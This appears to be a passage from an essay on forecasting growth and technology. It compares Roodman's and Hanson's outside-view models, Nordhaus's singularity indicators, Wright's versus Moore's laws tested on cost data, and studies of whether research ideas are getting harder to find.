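Hanson's rule is a good reason for low confidence in Yudkowsky's forecast but a weaker reason for confidence in Hanson's own, because a "growth mode" is also a new abstraction and history offers very few chances to test it. Hanson did look for a test. His model implies that farming emerged gradually from about 100,000 years ago, without the sudden burst of creativity that many archaeologists had placed 50,000 years ago. He cites finds that support this, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much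 later settlements. But these finds are evidence of what people could do, and only very indirect evidence of how fast their economy grew.

### Roodman's hyperbola with accidents

Roodman was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, when he tried a different outside view. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on the equivalent of about $400 a year each, up to 2019. Informally, his model says that if output is $y$, then

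$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^B + \delta + \text{random shocks}$$

The left side is the growth rate, $s$ measures reinvestment, and $\delta$ allows for things wearing out or being forgotten. $B$ matters most, because growth is exponential if $B$ is zero and hyperbolic if it is above zero. Von Foerster's doomsday equation is hyperbolic, with a $B$ close to 1 and no shocks. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the reinvestment part of the growth rate by almost half.

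Growth in the equation depends on the economy's current size and on luck, not on the date, so a plague or a bad harvest delays all later growth. In Open Philanthropy's plain-language account, Roodman shows twenty simulated histories that all start in 10,000 BCE. In one, the economy reaches infinite size by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE.

When Roodman's model starts from the real economy of 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make the explosion avoidable, but the model puts the probability of avoiding it at about 1 in $10^{69}$. That figure is very weak evidence about the real world, because it assumes the equation is right, and the chance that the equation is wrong is enormously larger.

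There are signs that Roodman's model is wrong. Roodman refitted it at each date using only earlier data and compared the next figure with the model's predicted range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of that range, and the figures since 1990 were all low in it. The industrial revolution was therefore more sudden than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. In a smooth version of the curve, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of about 11% a year from 2019, compared with an average of under 4% between 2000 and 2019. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter argues that slow periods tend to persist, and that allowing for this would delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years.

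Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047 either. He takes the result as a sign that output may still increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy may collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up to his model, the simulated economy began to grow explosively, then ran out of resources and fell to zero. He mainly concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

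Roodman also thinks that America's steady growth is harder to explain than the acceleration. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and most economists would expect something similar to continue. But economic models produce steady growth only if economists assume that an input such as technology or population grows at a fixed rate. If the economy funds all its own inputs, growth normally speeds up or dies away. This is a good argument against treating 1.7% as a law, but a trend isn't less reliable over the next ten years just because theorists can't explain it.

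The outside view's forecast depends on which past cases are treated as similar. Extrapolating from the last 200 years of a rich country gives steady growth, Hanson's jumps give an economy that doubles every few weeks, and Roodman's series gives infinite output around 2047. Choosing among them requires judging which features of the past matter, and that brings back some of the causal reasoning the outside view was supposed to avoid.

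### How many people lived in the year 1?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who works on the long-term effects of AI, doubted that anyone knew enough about ancient growth to fit such curves. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced the population figures in the economist Michael Kremer's classic 1993 paper. As far as he could tell, all the figures between 10,000 BCE and 400 BCE came from one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

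An error in a single population estimate can change whether growth appears to accelerate. Common estimates put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and every 1,130 years after it, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, 50% higher, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed. One database that Roodman used gives an uncertainty of 75% for that year's population.

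Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up around the industrial revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend, and he thinks a single increase in the growth rate fits the data at least as well. If the increase was a one-time event with its own causes, there is less historical reason to expect another explosion in growth.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the figures for the year 1 were indeed too poor to use, but he thought that removing them mostly left people with what they had believed before. The best data begin around 1500, and growth clearly accelerated after that, without the sharp break that a few separate exponentials would produce. He also thought that a model with several exponentials has so many adjustable numbers that a good fit is less impressive.

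Roodman had tested how sensitive his forecast was to such errors by raising or lowering all the old estimates, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. Garfinkel's criticism therefore weakens the claim of ten thousand years of continuous acceleration more than it weakens the date, which probably depends mostly on the last few centuries. But a curve supported by only a few centuries of good data is much less convincing than one that fits all of history since farming began.

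### Nordhaus looks for warning signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, asks what would appear in economic statistics if growth were about to explode. He starts from the claim of Kurzweil and others that ever cheaper computing will eventually speed up the whole economy.

Whether cheaper computing speeds up growth in the whole economy depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, above all human work. If computing makes up 2% of all costs and improves by 50% a year, it adds about one percentage point to economic growth. If firms then replace workers with cheaper computers, computing's share of costs might rise to 20%, and the same improvement would add ten points. If computers can't do the remaining work, their share of costs falls as they get cheaper, and the parts of the economy that improve slowly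 limit overall growth. The same graph of computer prices is consistent with either case, however long the trend has lasted.

Nordhaus therefore tested whether machines and software were taking over a growing part of the American economy. The forum discussion summarises six tests:

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
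| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising, but would need about 100 years |
| Capital goods get cheap very fast | They did so slowly, apart from computers |
| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was slowly falling |
| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would need over 100 years |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

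Only two of the six tests indicated acceleration, in both cases about a century away. (Futurism reported two out of seven for an earlier version of the paper.) Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near", and offered the tests as an early warning in case that changed.

Nordhaus's projections are more useful as a warning than as a forecast. His figure of a century comes from extending two slow trends in a straight line, and those trends would be among the first to change if AI began to replace workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and reduce labour's share of income. Nordhaus was therefore watching the right quantities, although they could still look normal until shortly before the change.

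The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now provides monthly updates of a set of indicators based on his. In July 2026 it reported "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The lab's director, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, is more hopeful about productivity. According to Fortune (2026), he estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, but he wanted several more periods of such growth before calling it a trend. An Economist article, reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, put the figure at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average.

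Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) also question whether productivity even grows exponentially. *Is Growth Additive?* compares two models of productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. In the exponential model, each year's expected gain is proportional to the level already reached. In the additive model, the expected gain is constant, so the percentage growth rate gradually falls. The additive model fitted the data better across countries and periods, and gave better long-term forecasts. In an equation like Roodman's but without wear or shocks, additive growth corresponds to a $B$ of −1. Total output can still grow faster than this, because labour and capital grow too.

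## Statistical tests of time against cumulative production, 2013 to 2022

Hanson advised people to test new ideas on familiar things before applying them to strange ones. Ordinary manufactured goods are good for testing time against effort because companies and governments have kept long records of their costs and production. Researchers can use the total number made so far as a rough measure of effort and check whether it predicts costs better than the date does.

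### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built to the same design doubled. Under Wright's law, which generalises this to other products, unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the number of units made since the start. The usual explanation is that workers get quicker with practice and managers find better ways to organise the work. But *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at factories making a fixed design, not at improvements from new designs.

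The rival rule extends Moore's Law from chips to other products, and holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage every year. If $c$ is the cost of one unit, $t$ the time in years and $x$ cumulative production, the two rules are

$$c = c_0\,e^{-mt} \quad \text{(Moore)} \qquad\qquad c = B\,x^{-w} \quad \text{(Wright)}$$

Here $c_0$ and $B$ are constants, $m$ is the yearly rate of decline, and $w$ measures how strongly cost responds to production. Doubling $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$, so Wright's 20% corresponds to a $w$ of 0.32.

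The choice between the rules matters for governments as well as forecasters. If Wright's law describes a cause, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them, but if only time matters, buying more would not make the price fall any faster.

### Why the two rules usually agree

According to Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*, the political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two rules are equivalent when production grows exponentially. The proof takes two lines. Suppose cumulative production starts at $x_0$ and grows at a rate $g$, so that $x = x_0e^{gt}$. Then $t = \ln(x/x_0)/g$, and putting this into Moore's rule gives

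$$c = c_0\,e^{-mt} = c_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-m/g}$$

This is Wright's law with $w = m/g$. In a hypothetical example, a product's cumulative production doubles every three years and its cost falls by 20% in the same time.

| Year | Cumulative production | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 |
| 3 | 2,000 | $80 |
| 6 | 4,000 | $64 |
| 9 | 8,000 | $51 |
| 12 | 16,000 | $41 |

Under Moore's rule, the cost falls 7.2% a year. Under Wright's law, it falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Both fit every row exactly, and their forecasts differ only if the growth rate of production changes. Suppose the factory stops expanding in year 12 and keeps making about 3,300 units a year. By year 24 it has made about 55,600 units in total, and Wright's law gives a cost of $27, while Moore's rule gives $17. If the factory closed for those twelve years, the cost would stay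 at $41 under Wright's law but still fall to $17 under Moore's rule.

Real production grows less regularly than this, but adding it up into a cumulative total smooths out the fluctuations. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, give an example from American military aviation between January 1942 and January 1944. The monthly growth rate of production typically varied by 4.7 percentage points around its average, while the growth rate of cumulative production varied by only about 0.6 points. Cumulative production therefore tends to look like a straight line over time on a logarithmic scale, and a statistician who puts both time and cumulative production into one equation can barely separate their effects.

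### Sixty-two technologies

For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer. They tested each forecasting rule by hindcasting, which means fitting the rule to the data before some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards. They repeated this for every possible starting year and every later year in each record.

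"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" (2013) tested six rules: Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a rule based on yearly production, and two rules that combined variables.

| Rule | What cost depends on | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, delayed | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
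| Moore | Time | Slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Yearly production | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and yearly production | Worse far ahead |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast badly |

The differences between the first five rules were small. Errors grew faster under Moore's rule than under Wright's, but the difference was borderline significant at the usual 5% level. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so the reliability of a trend line depends more on the technology than on the variable used to forecast it.

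Nagy and colleagues used the cost of electricity from home solar panels to show how quickly forecast errors grow. From data up to 2009, they forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the expected error grew from a factor of two to a factor of about five between 2020 and 2030.

Wright's narrow win also overstates how well his law would forecast in practice, because the test used the cumulative production that factories actually reached. A forecaster would have to predict that production and would sometimes get it wrong, whereas Moore's rule requires only the date.

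Sahal's argument implies this near-tie. In almost every record, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured $w$ was close to $m/g$. Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that telling the rules apart would require examples where production did not grow exponentially, which their database lacked. They suspected that Moore's rule would do significantly worse over longer periods, partly because information technology had improved faster than exponentially over many decades.

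*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. The two rules' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so a forecaster gains little from using one to check the other.

### How wrong a trend line is likely to be

Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost, as most people do with Moore's Law. That method treats any departure from the line as temporary. If a shortage of materials has pushed up the price of solar panels, next year's forecast drops back to the line.

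Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest price instead. They model the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year, $y$ changes by an average amount $\mu$, the drift, plus a random shock $n_t$ whose typical size is $K$. The effect of a shock doesn't fade, so one unusual year shifts every later value of $y$. The estimated drift is the last value of $y$ minus the first, divided by the number of years, so it depends only on the first and last costs in the record.

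If there are $m$ past yearly changes to learn from, the variance of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead (the square of its typical error) is about

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which affects the forecast more with every year of extrapolation. For a forecast 17 years ahead from 33 past changes, the terms are 17 and 8.8. With only five past changes, the second term would be 58, more than three times the first, and uncertainty about the drift would dominate.

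Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, mostly from the same database that Nagy and colleagues had used. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The probable reason is that shocks persist, with a bad year tending to follow a bad year. Adding a persistence term, $\theta$, and setting it to 0.63 for all technologies gave a good match. If $A$ stands for the bracket in the first formula, $\tau + \tau^2/m$, the variance becomes

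$$K^2\,\frac{(1+\theta)^2A - 2\theta\,(1 + A/m)}{1+\theta^2}$$

Their example is the price of solar modules, the panels without the rest of the installation. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The drift was −0.10, the typical shock 0.15, and there were 33 past changes. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is

$$0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 17} \approx \$0.15$$

The variance formula gives 1.07, so the typical error in $y$ is about 1.03, or a factor of 2.8 in price. About 95% of the possibilities fall within two typical errors, between 2 cents and $1.18. The chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is 5%, but it would be only about 1% if shocks didn't persist.

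The forecast's central estimate for 2023 was about 30 cents in 2013 dollars, or roughly 33 cents in 2020 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the real cost that year at about 26 cents in 2020 dollars. Costs fell somewhat faster than expected but stayed well within the forecast's error range.

The range is very wide for a technology with one of the steadier records, and technologies that improve faster are harder to predict. Across the 53 technologies, the typical yearly shock was roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement. A trend line for a technology whose cost halves every year or two therefore needs much wider error bars than one for milk, whose cost fell 2% a year with very small shocks.

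A selection effect also makes trend lines look safer than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly got cheaper over their full records, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster near the start of each record couldn't have known which technologies to remove. The results therefore show how well trends continue in technologies already known to have got cheaper, which is a somewhat easier question than the one investors face.

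### Nordhaus's warning

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warns economists against building the slope of cost against cumulative production into their models of energy and climate policy. Plotting the two and reading off that slope is the obvious way for a government to estimate whether buying more of something will make it cheaper.

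One problem is that lower prices increase sales, so cost can fall as cumulative production rises even if producing more doesn't reduce cost. For example, a product's cost might fall 3% a year for reasons unrelated to how many units anyone makes, such as better materials from another industry. If each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%, and rising incomes would increase sales by 5% a year anyway, production grows 8% a year. On a graph of cost against cumulative production, each 8% increase in production then accompanies a 3% fall in cost, so the measured $w$ is 3/8. That looks like a 23% saving with each doubling of production, although producing more saves nothing in this example.

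Lafond and colleagues restate Nordhaus's model in a general form. If $a$ is the yearly fall in cost from outside causes, $b$ the true effect of production, $d$ the outside growth in demand, and $\varepsilon$ the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1%, then the measured slope is

$$w = \frac{a + bd}{a\varepsilon + d}$$

This equals $b$ only when $a$ is zero. If each doubling of production in the example actually saved 10%, so that $b$ is 0.15, the graph would show a saving of about 28%. A minister who relied on the graph would expect a subsidy to save nearly three times as much as it could.

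Putting time and production in the same equation should, in principle, separate their effects. Sahal's result makes this hard in practice, because the two variables rise together so closely that small changes in the data or the method can shift the estimated effect from one to the other. Lafond and colleagues report that, in the data Nordhaus used, adding a time trend could change the estimated effect of production by more than a factor of ten. The same problem probably also explains why the rule that combined time with production forecast so badly in the tests by Nagy and colleagues.

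### The war as an experiment

Researchers needed a period when production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in the American war effort of 1940 to 1945.

Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. The armed forces ordered what the battlefield required, and a War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Low prices therefore did little to raise demand. Production also shot up, levelled off and then fell, sometimes within months, so it didn't grow exponentially for long. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month that September, and was making far fewer by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even as output declined. This counts against the idea that cars were cheap only because Ford was making many at once, but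 either the passage of time or accumulated experience could explain the fall in labour.

To separate the two, Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data. The first has monthly figures for the labour hours that went into each aircraft, ship or vehicle, in 152 series that include 23 from Ford's archives. The second has early and late costs for 523 military products, which they got by matching official production figures with a formerly secret handbook in the US National Archives. The third tracks contract prices for branches of the War Department. In each set they estimated

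$$\Delta \log c = -a - b\,\Delta \log x$$

where $\Delta$ means the change from one month to the next. In the first set, the hours per unit fell about 6.6% a month. Cumulative production grew about 20% a month and $b$ was 0.217, so experience accounts for 4.4 points of the fall. The time trend, $a$, accounts for the other 2.2.

| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Share from production experience | Share from the time trend |
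|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 series | 0.8% | 46% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend mattered about equally, in "roughly similar proportions" according to the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). Experience does best in the labour figures, which isn't surprising because they come mainly from the aircraft industry, where Wright first noticed the effect.

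The split between experience and time is only approximate. Even in wartime, the correlation between time and cumulative production was between 0.59 and 0.86 in the three datasets, lower than in most peacetime data but still high. Nobody knows exactly how much experience manufacturers had before the war, and other plausible assumptions raise the time trend's share to as much as 70%. The contract prices are the weakest evidence. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch its own time trend, the labour result held, but the estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, with margins of error wide enough that the test could have missed a real effect.

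The time trend includes everything that made a product cheaper without depending on how many units factories had already made, from new machines to ideas borrowed from other industries. In the labour data, it comes to about 23% a year. That must reflect what people did between 1940 and 1945, not the passage of time itself, and factories were installing a great deal of machinery in those years. Earlier research on the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers, also suggests that investment in equipment mattered. A 1965 study by Rapping attributed most of the saving in labour to learning, but Thompson (2001), with better data on the yards' equipment, attributed most of it to investment.

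"Experience" has the same problem, because a factory that has made more units has often also spent more on research into its methods. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for each product. Their result is good evidence that large orders lower costs, but it doesn't show how much of the saving came from practice on the factory floor.

### The case for time

The strongest support for time as a predictor comes from studies that compare new designs instead of repeated copies of an old one. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, examined 28 areas of technology and used the number of patents as one measure of effort. Performance improved exponentially with time even in areas where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. In the 2016 journal version, time accounted for over 70% of the variation in the logarithm of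 performance in all 28 areas, while patents accounted for less than half in nine of them.

They conclude that Moore's rule suits long-term progress across many designs, and that Wright's suits a single design in one factory. In their summary, they call Wright's law "a shadow of Moore's Law" when the design changes. This division is sensible and fits what Wright studied. The wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs, so their results may not carry over to a product that engineers redesign every two years.

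But patents are a poor measure of effort. Companies file more of them when the law or their legal strategy changes, and many patents protect trivial improvements. A noisy measure would fit badly even if effort caused all the progress. The result is evidence against using patent counts to forecast, and much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that progress depends on the work put in. (Research spending and the number of researchers are more direct measures, and economists have since studied both.)

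Another argument against Wright's law is that technologies often improve a good deal in the laboratory before they go on sale, when there is hardly any production to learn from. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee showing this. Something other than manufacturing experience must drive that progress, though it needn't be time.

A 2023 study, *Technological knowledge progress*, applied the same family of rules to whole countries, with mixed results. In data from 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017, progress rose with time, as Moore's rule predicts, while estimates based on Wright's law suggested that slow learning was holding the countries back. The study used income per person as a proxy for production, so it is only an indirect test of Wright's law, which was formulated to describe the cost of making aircraft.

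### Good forecasts without a cause

These results give Hanson's side some support. Forecasts based only on a technology's past costs could be almost as accurate as forecasts that also used its actual future production. People with far more knowledge have often done worse. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. Baumgärtner and Farmer write that climate economists' large models, which underlie many climate scenarios, used to overestimate the future cost of renewable energy substantially, while simple extrapolations did quite well. The structure of those models may not have been the cause, however, since most of the remaining gap for solar in recent scenarios disappears when the models start from up-to-date prices.

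Yudkowsky's side can reply that the tests also explain why the date is a good predictor, since production grew at a fairly steady rate in almost every record. The wartime data, from a period when growth was not steady, show that production had an effect of its own. They don't show that effort explains everything, and roughly half the decline has not been attributed to any measured cause.

This evidence can't settle the argument about AI for either side. Human engineers did the work in every record, so the tests don't cover research done by another kind of mind. They also cover only the cost of things that already exist. A product enters such a database only after it has been made for years, and nobody has used these records to check forecasts of when an invention will first work. The hindcasts give some support to Moravec's and Kurzweil's trends in the price of computing, but none to their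 dates for human-level machines.

These tests also reveal little about which parts of a trend are about to stop improving, so a forecaster can gain by examining the parts separately. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of renewable energy into components, much as Moore did with chips in 1975. For solar power, the modules and the rest of the installation have both become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen at all, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. If this continues, wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never fall below about $35, whereas a single exponential fitted to the total cost would keep falling toward zero.

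Moore's law and Wright's law should begin to give different forecasts for solar power. If solar and wind installations kept growing at their recent rate, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Extending the trend in time gives a solar cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law, costs fall more slowly when production grows more slowly, and plausible scenarios give $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer use the time trend for simplicity and call the best method "an open question". The gap between the two forecasts is smaller than the uncertainty in either, so the actual cost in 2050 may not show which method is better.

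## How much research each doubling takes, 2017 to 2026

Economists have also measured research effort directly, instead of using cumulative production as a stand-in, and this work is the closest anyone has come to the graph of effort against results that Yudkowsky wanted. The best-known attempt is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), first circulated as a working paper in late 2016. It found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

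### Counting researchers

Bloom and colleagues start from a simple equation:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

Research productivity is the rate of improvement divided by the research effort. If 100 researchers improve a product by 3% a year, and it later takes 200 to achieve the same 3%, research productivity has halved.

Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by adding up what dozens of semiconductor companies spent on research and dividing the total by the wages of skilled workers. Dividing by wages should also correct for changes in talent, because a company that hires less able researchers can pay them less. By this measure, research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

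Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarises the results for farming, where yields of the main American crops rose by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009 while research on them grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. In medicine, the years of life saved per researcher fell by a factor of 1.2 to 25 for heart disease and various cancers. Across the American economy, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity now grows more slowly. They calculated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

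### What the line would have done with constant effort

The table uses the chip figures to estimate how Moore's Law would have gone if the industry had never hired more researchers. It assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and that each percentage gain gets harder as chips improve, at the rate that fits the 18-fold increase. Both columns of transistor counts start at 2,250, the number in Intel's first microprocessor.

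| Year | Research effort (1971 = 1) | Transistors on the trend line | Transistors with 1971's effort | Doubling time with 1971's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2 years |
| 1981 | 2 | 72,000 | 32,000 | 3.3 years |
| 1991 | 3.8 | 2.3 million | 180,000 | 4.7 years |
| 2001 | 7.5 | 74 million | 670,000 | 6 years |
| 2014 | 18 | 6.7 billion | 2.5 million | 7.8 years |

If research effort had stayed constant, chips in 2014 would have been about as complex as the trend line predicts for 1991. Transistor counts would have doubled ten times instead of 21 or 22, and the line on the logarithmic graph would have bent from the start.

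The actual line stayed nearly straight because research effort doubled about every ten years. Anyone who extended the line was also forecasting, usually without knowing it, that companies would keep paying for that increase.

### The idea production function

Economists describe the link between research and progress with an equation called the idea production function:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,A^{\varphi}\,L^{\lambda}$$

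$A$ is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and $dA/dt$ is how much researchers add to it per year. $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets how much they achieve.

The exponent $\lambda$, usually between 0 and 1, describes how well researchers work in parallel. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much because some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes.

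The exponent $\varphi$ measures the net effect of past discoveries on new ones. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, as when engineers design chips on better computers, but they can also make new ones harder, because researchers have already found the easy ideas. $\varphi$ is positive if the first effect is larger and negative if the second is.

Exponential growth needs more than a positive $\varphi$. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

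$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{\delta L^{\lambda}}{A^{1-\varphi}}$$

With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate stays constant only if $\varphi$ is 1. The economist Paul Romer assumed that $\varphi$ was 1 in a 1990 model, in which doubling the number of researchers would permanently raise growth from, say, 3% a year to 6%. Kurzweil made the same assumption in his model of computing. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, pointed out in 1995 that research effort had risen greatly without any such increase in growth, and proposed a $\varphi$ below 1. Romer said in a 2018 interview that he thought Jones was right.

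When $\varphi$ is below 1, technology can still grow exponentially if the number of researchers does. If $L$ grows at a rate $n$, the growth rate of $A$ settles at

$$g = \frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}\,n$$

For chips, $g$ was about 35% a year (a doubling every two years, with continuous compounding) and $n$ about 6.7%, so $\lambda/(1-\varphi)$ was about 5.2. If $\lambda$ is 1, as in the table, $\varphi$ is about 0.8. With those values, each researcher added far more transistors per year in 2014 than in 1971, but raised the count by a much smaller percentage.

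The ratio of 5.2 doesn't determine $\lambda$ and $\varphi$ separately. If $\lambda$ were only 0.5, the extra researchers would have contributed less, and constant effort would have produced 13 doublings instead of ten. The trend bends in either case.

### Did effort really grow 18-fold?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tested how easily they could eliminate the 18-fold increase in research effort. Bloom and colleagues had already calculated that excluding research unrelated to semiconductors at companies such as Intel and IBM reduces the increase to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues then added three assumptions of their own. They halved the figure because semiconductor research now also covers products such as solar cells and sensors, divided it by four in case the best engineers had moved to software, and halved it again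 because old companies become bureaucratic. The result is half as much effort as in 1971.

Only the first step has much data behind it, and Guzey and colleagues present the rest as a hypothetical exercise. They find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. The step about bureaucracy matters less to a forecaster than to an economist, because a company that has slowed down needs more researchers for the next doubling, whatever the reason.

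With an 8-fold increase, constant effort would still have produced fewer than 12 doublings by 2014. Bloom and colleagues replied to the essay by asking whether anyone really believed that as many researchers of constant quality worked on Moore's Law in 1975 as in 2005. The size of the increase in research effort is uncertain, but it would have to be almost zero for the straight line to reflect constant effort.

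### What counts as an idea

The result also depends on how progress is measured. Chips gained transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Using the same transistor counts, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over that period if an idea is defined as adding a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if an idea is defined as adding a fixed percentage.

Guzey and colleagues complained that Bloom and colleagues measured progress in percentages for chips and crops but in years of life gained for medicine. Bloom and colleagues answered that ideas have no natural unit, and that they were studying whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If a field needs more and more research to improve by the same amount each year, exponential growth in that field must be even harder to achieve.

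To extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a forecaster needs to know how much research it takes to keep the percentage gain constant. Whether each researcher's ideas are getting better or worse is a separate question.

Guzey and colleagues have a stronger objection to the figures for the whole economy, which use total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Bloom and colleagues chose it because research in old fields may get harder while people keep opening new ones, much as Kurzweil's replacement technologies take over from exhausted ones. But this measure fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while crop yields rose 16% and the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Productivity depends on many things besides research, including recessions and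 regulation, so the economy-wide figures are much weaker evidence than those for chips.

### Harder to find, or harder to profit from?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separated two steps that Bloom and colleagues had combined. They asked first how many patents companies get for their research, and then how much companies grow when they get more patents. They matched patents to census records of nearly all American private companies from 1977 to 2021.

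They found no decline in the first step. Patents per dollar of research fell among the publicly traded companies that many earlier studies relied on, but rose among companies as a whole. In the late 1970s, a company that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents (an elasticity of 0.26), and by the 2010s about 39% more (an elasticity of 0.48). The results were similar for "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

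The second step, from patents to sales per worker, hadn't weakened either. In the late 1970s, companies whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster increased their sales per worker 1.2 points faster. By 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. Growth fell after the early 2000s because of other factors that affected all companies.

Asterisk attributes this to less productive companies taking market share from more productive ones, so that good inventions raise the economy's average productivity less than they used to. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) offers another explanation, based on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. It finds that research raises a company's productivity more than before but also makes rivals' technology obsolete sooner. Each company therefore gains from its research, but much of that gain comes from competitors' losses.

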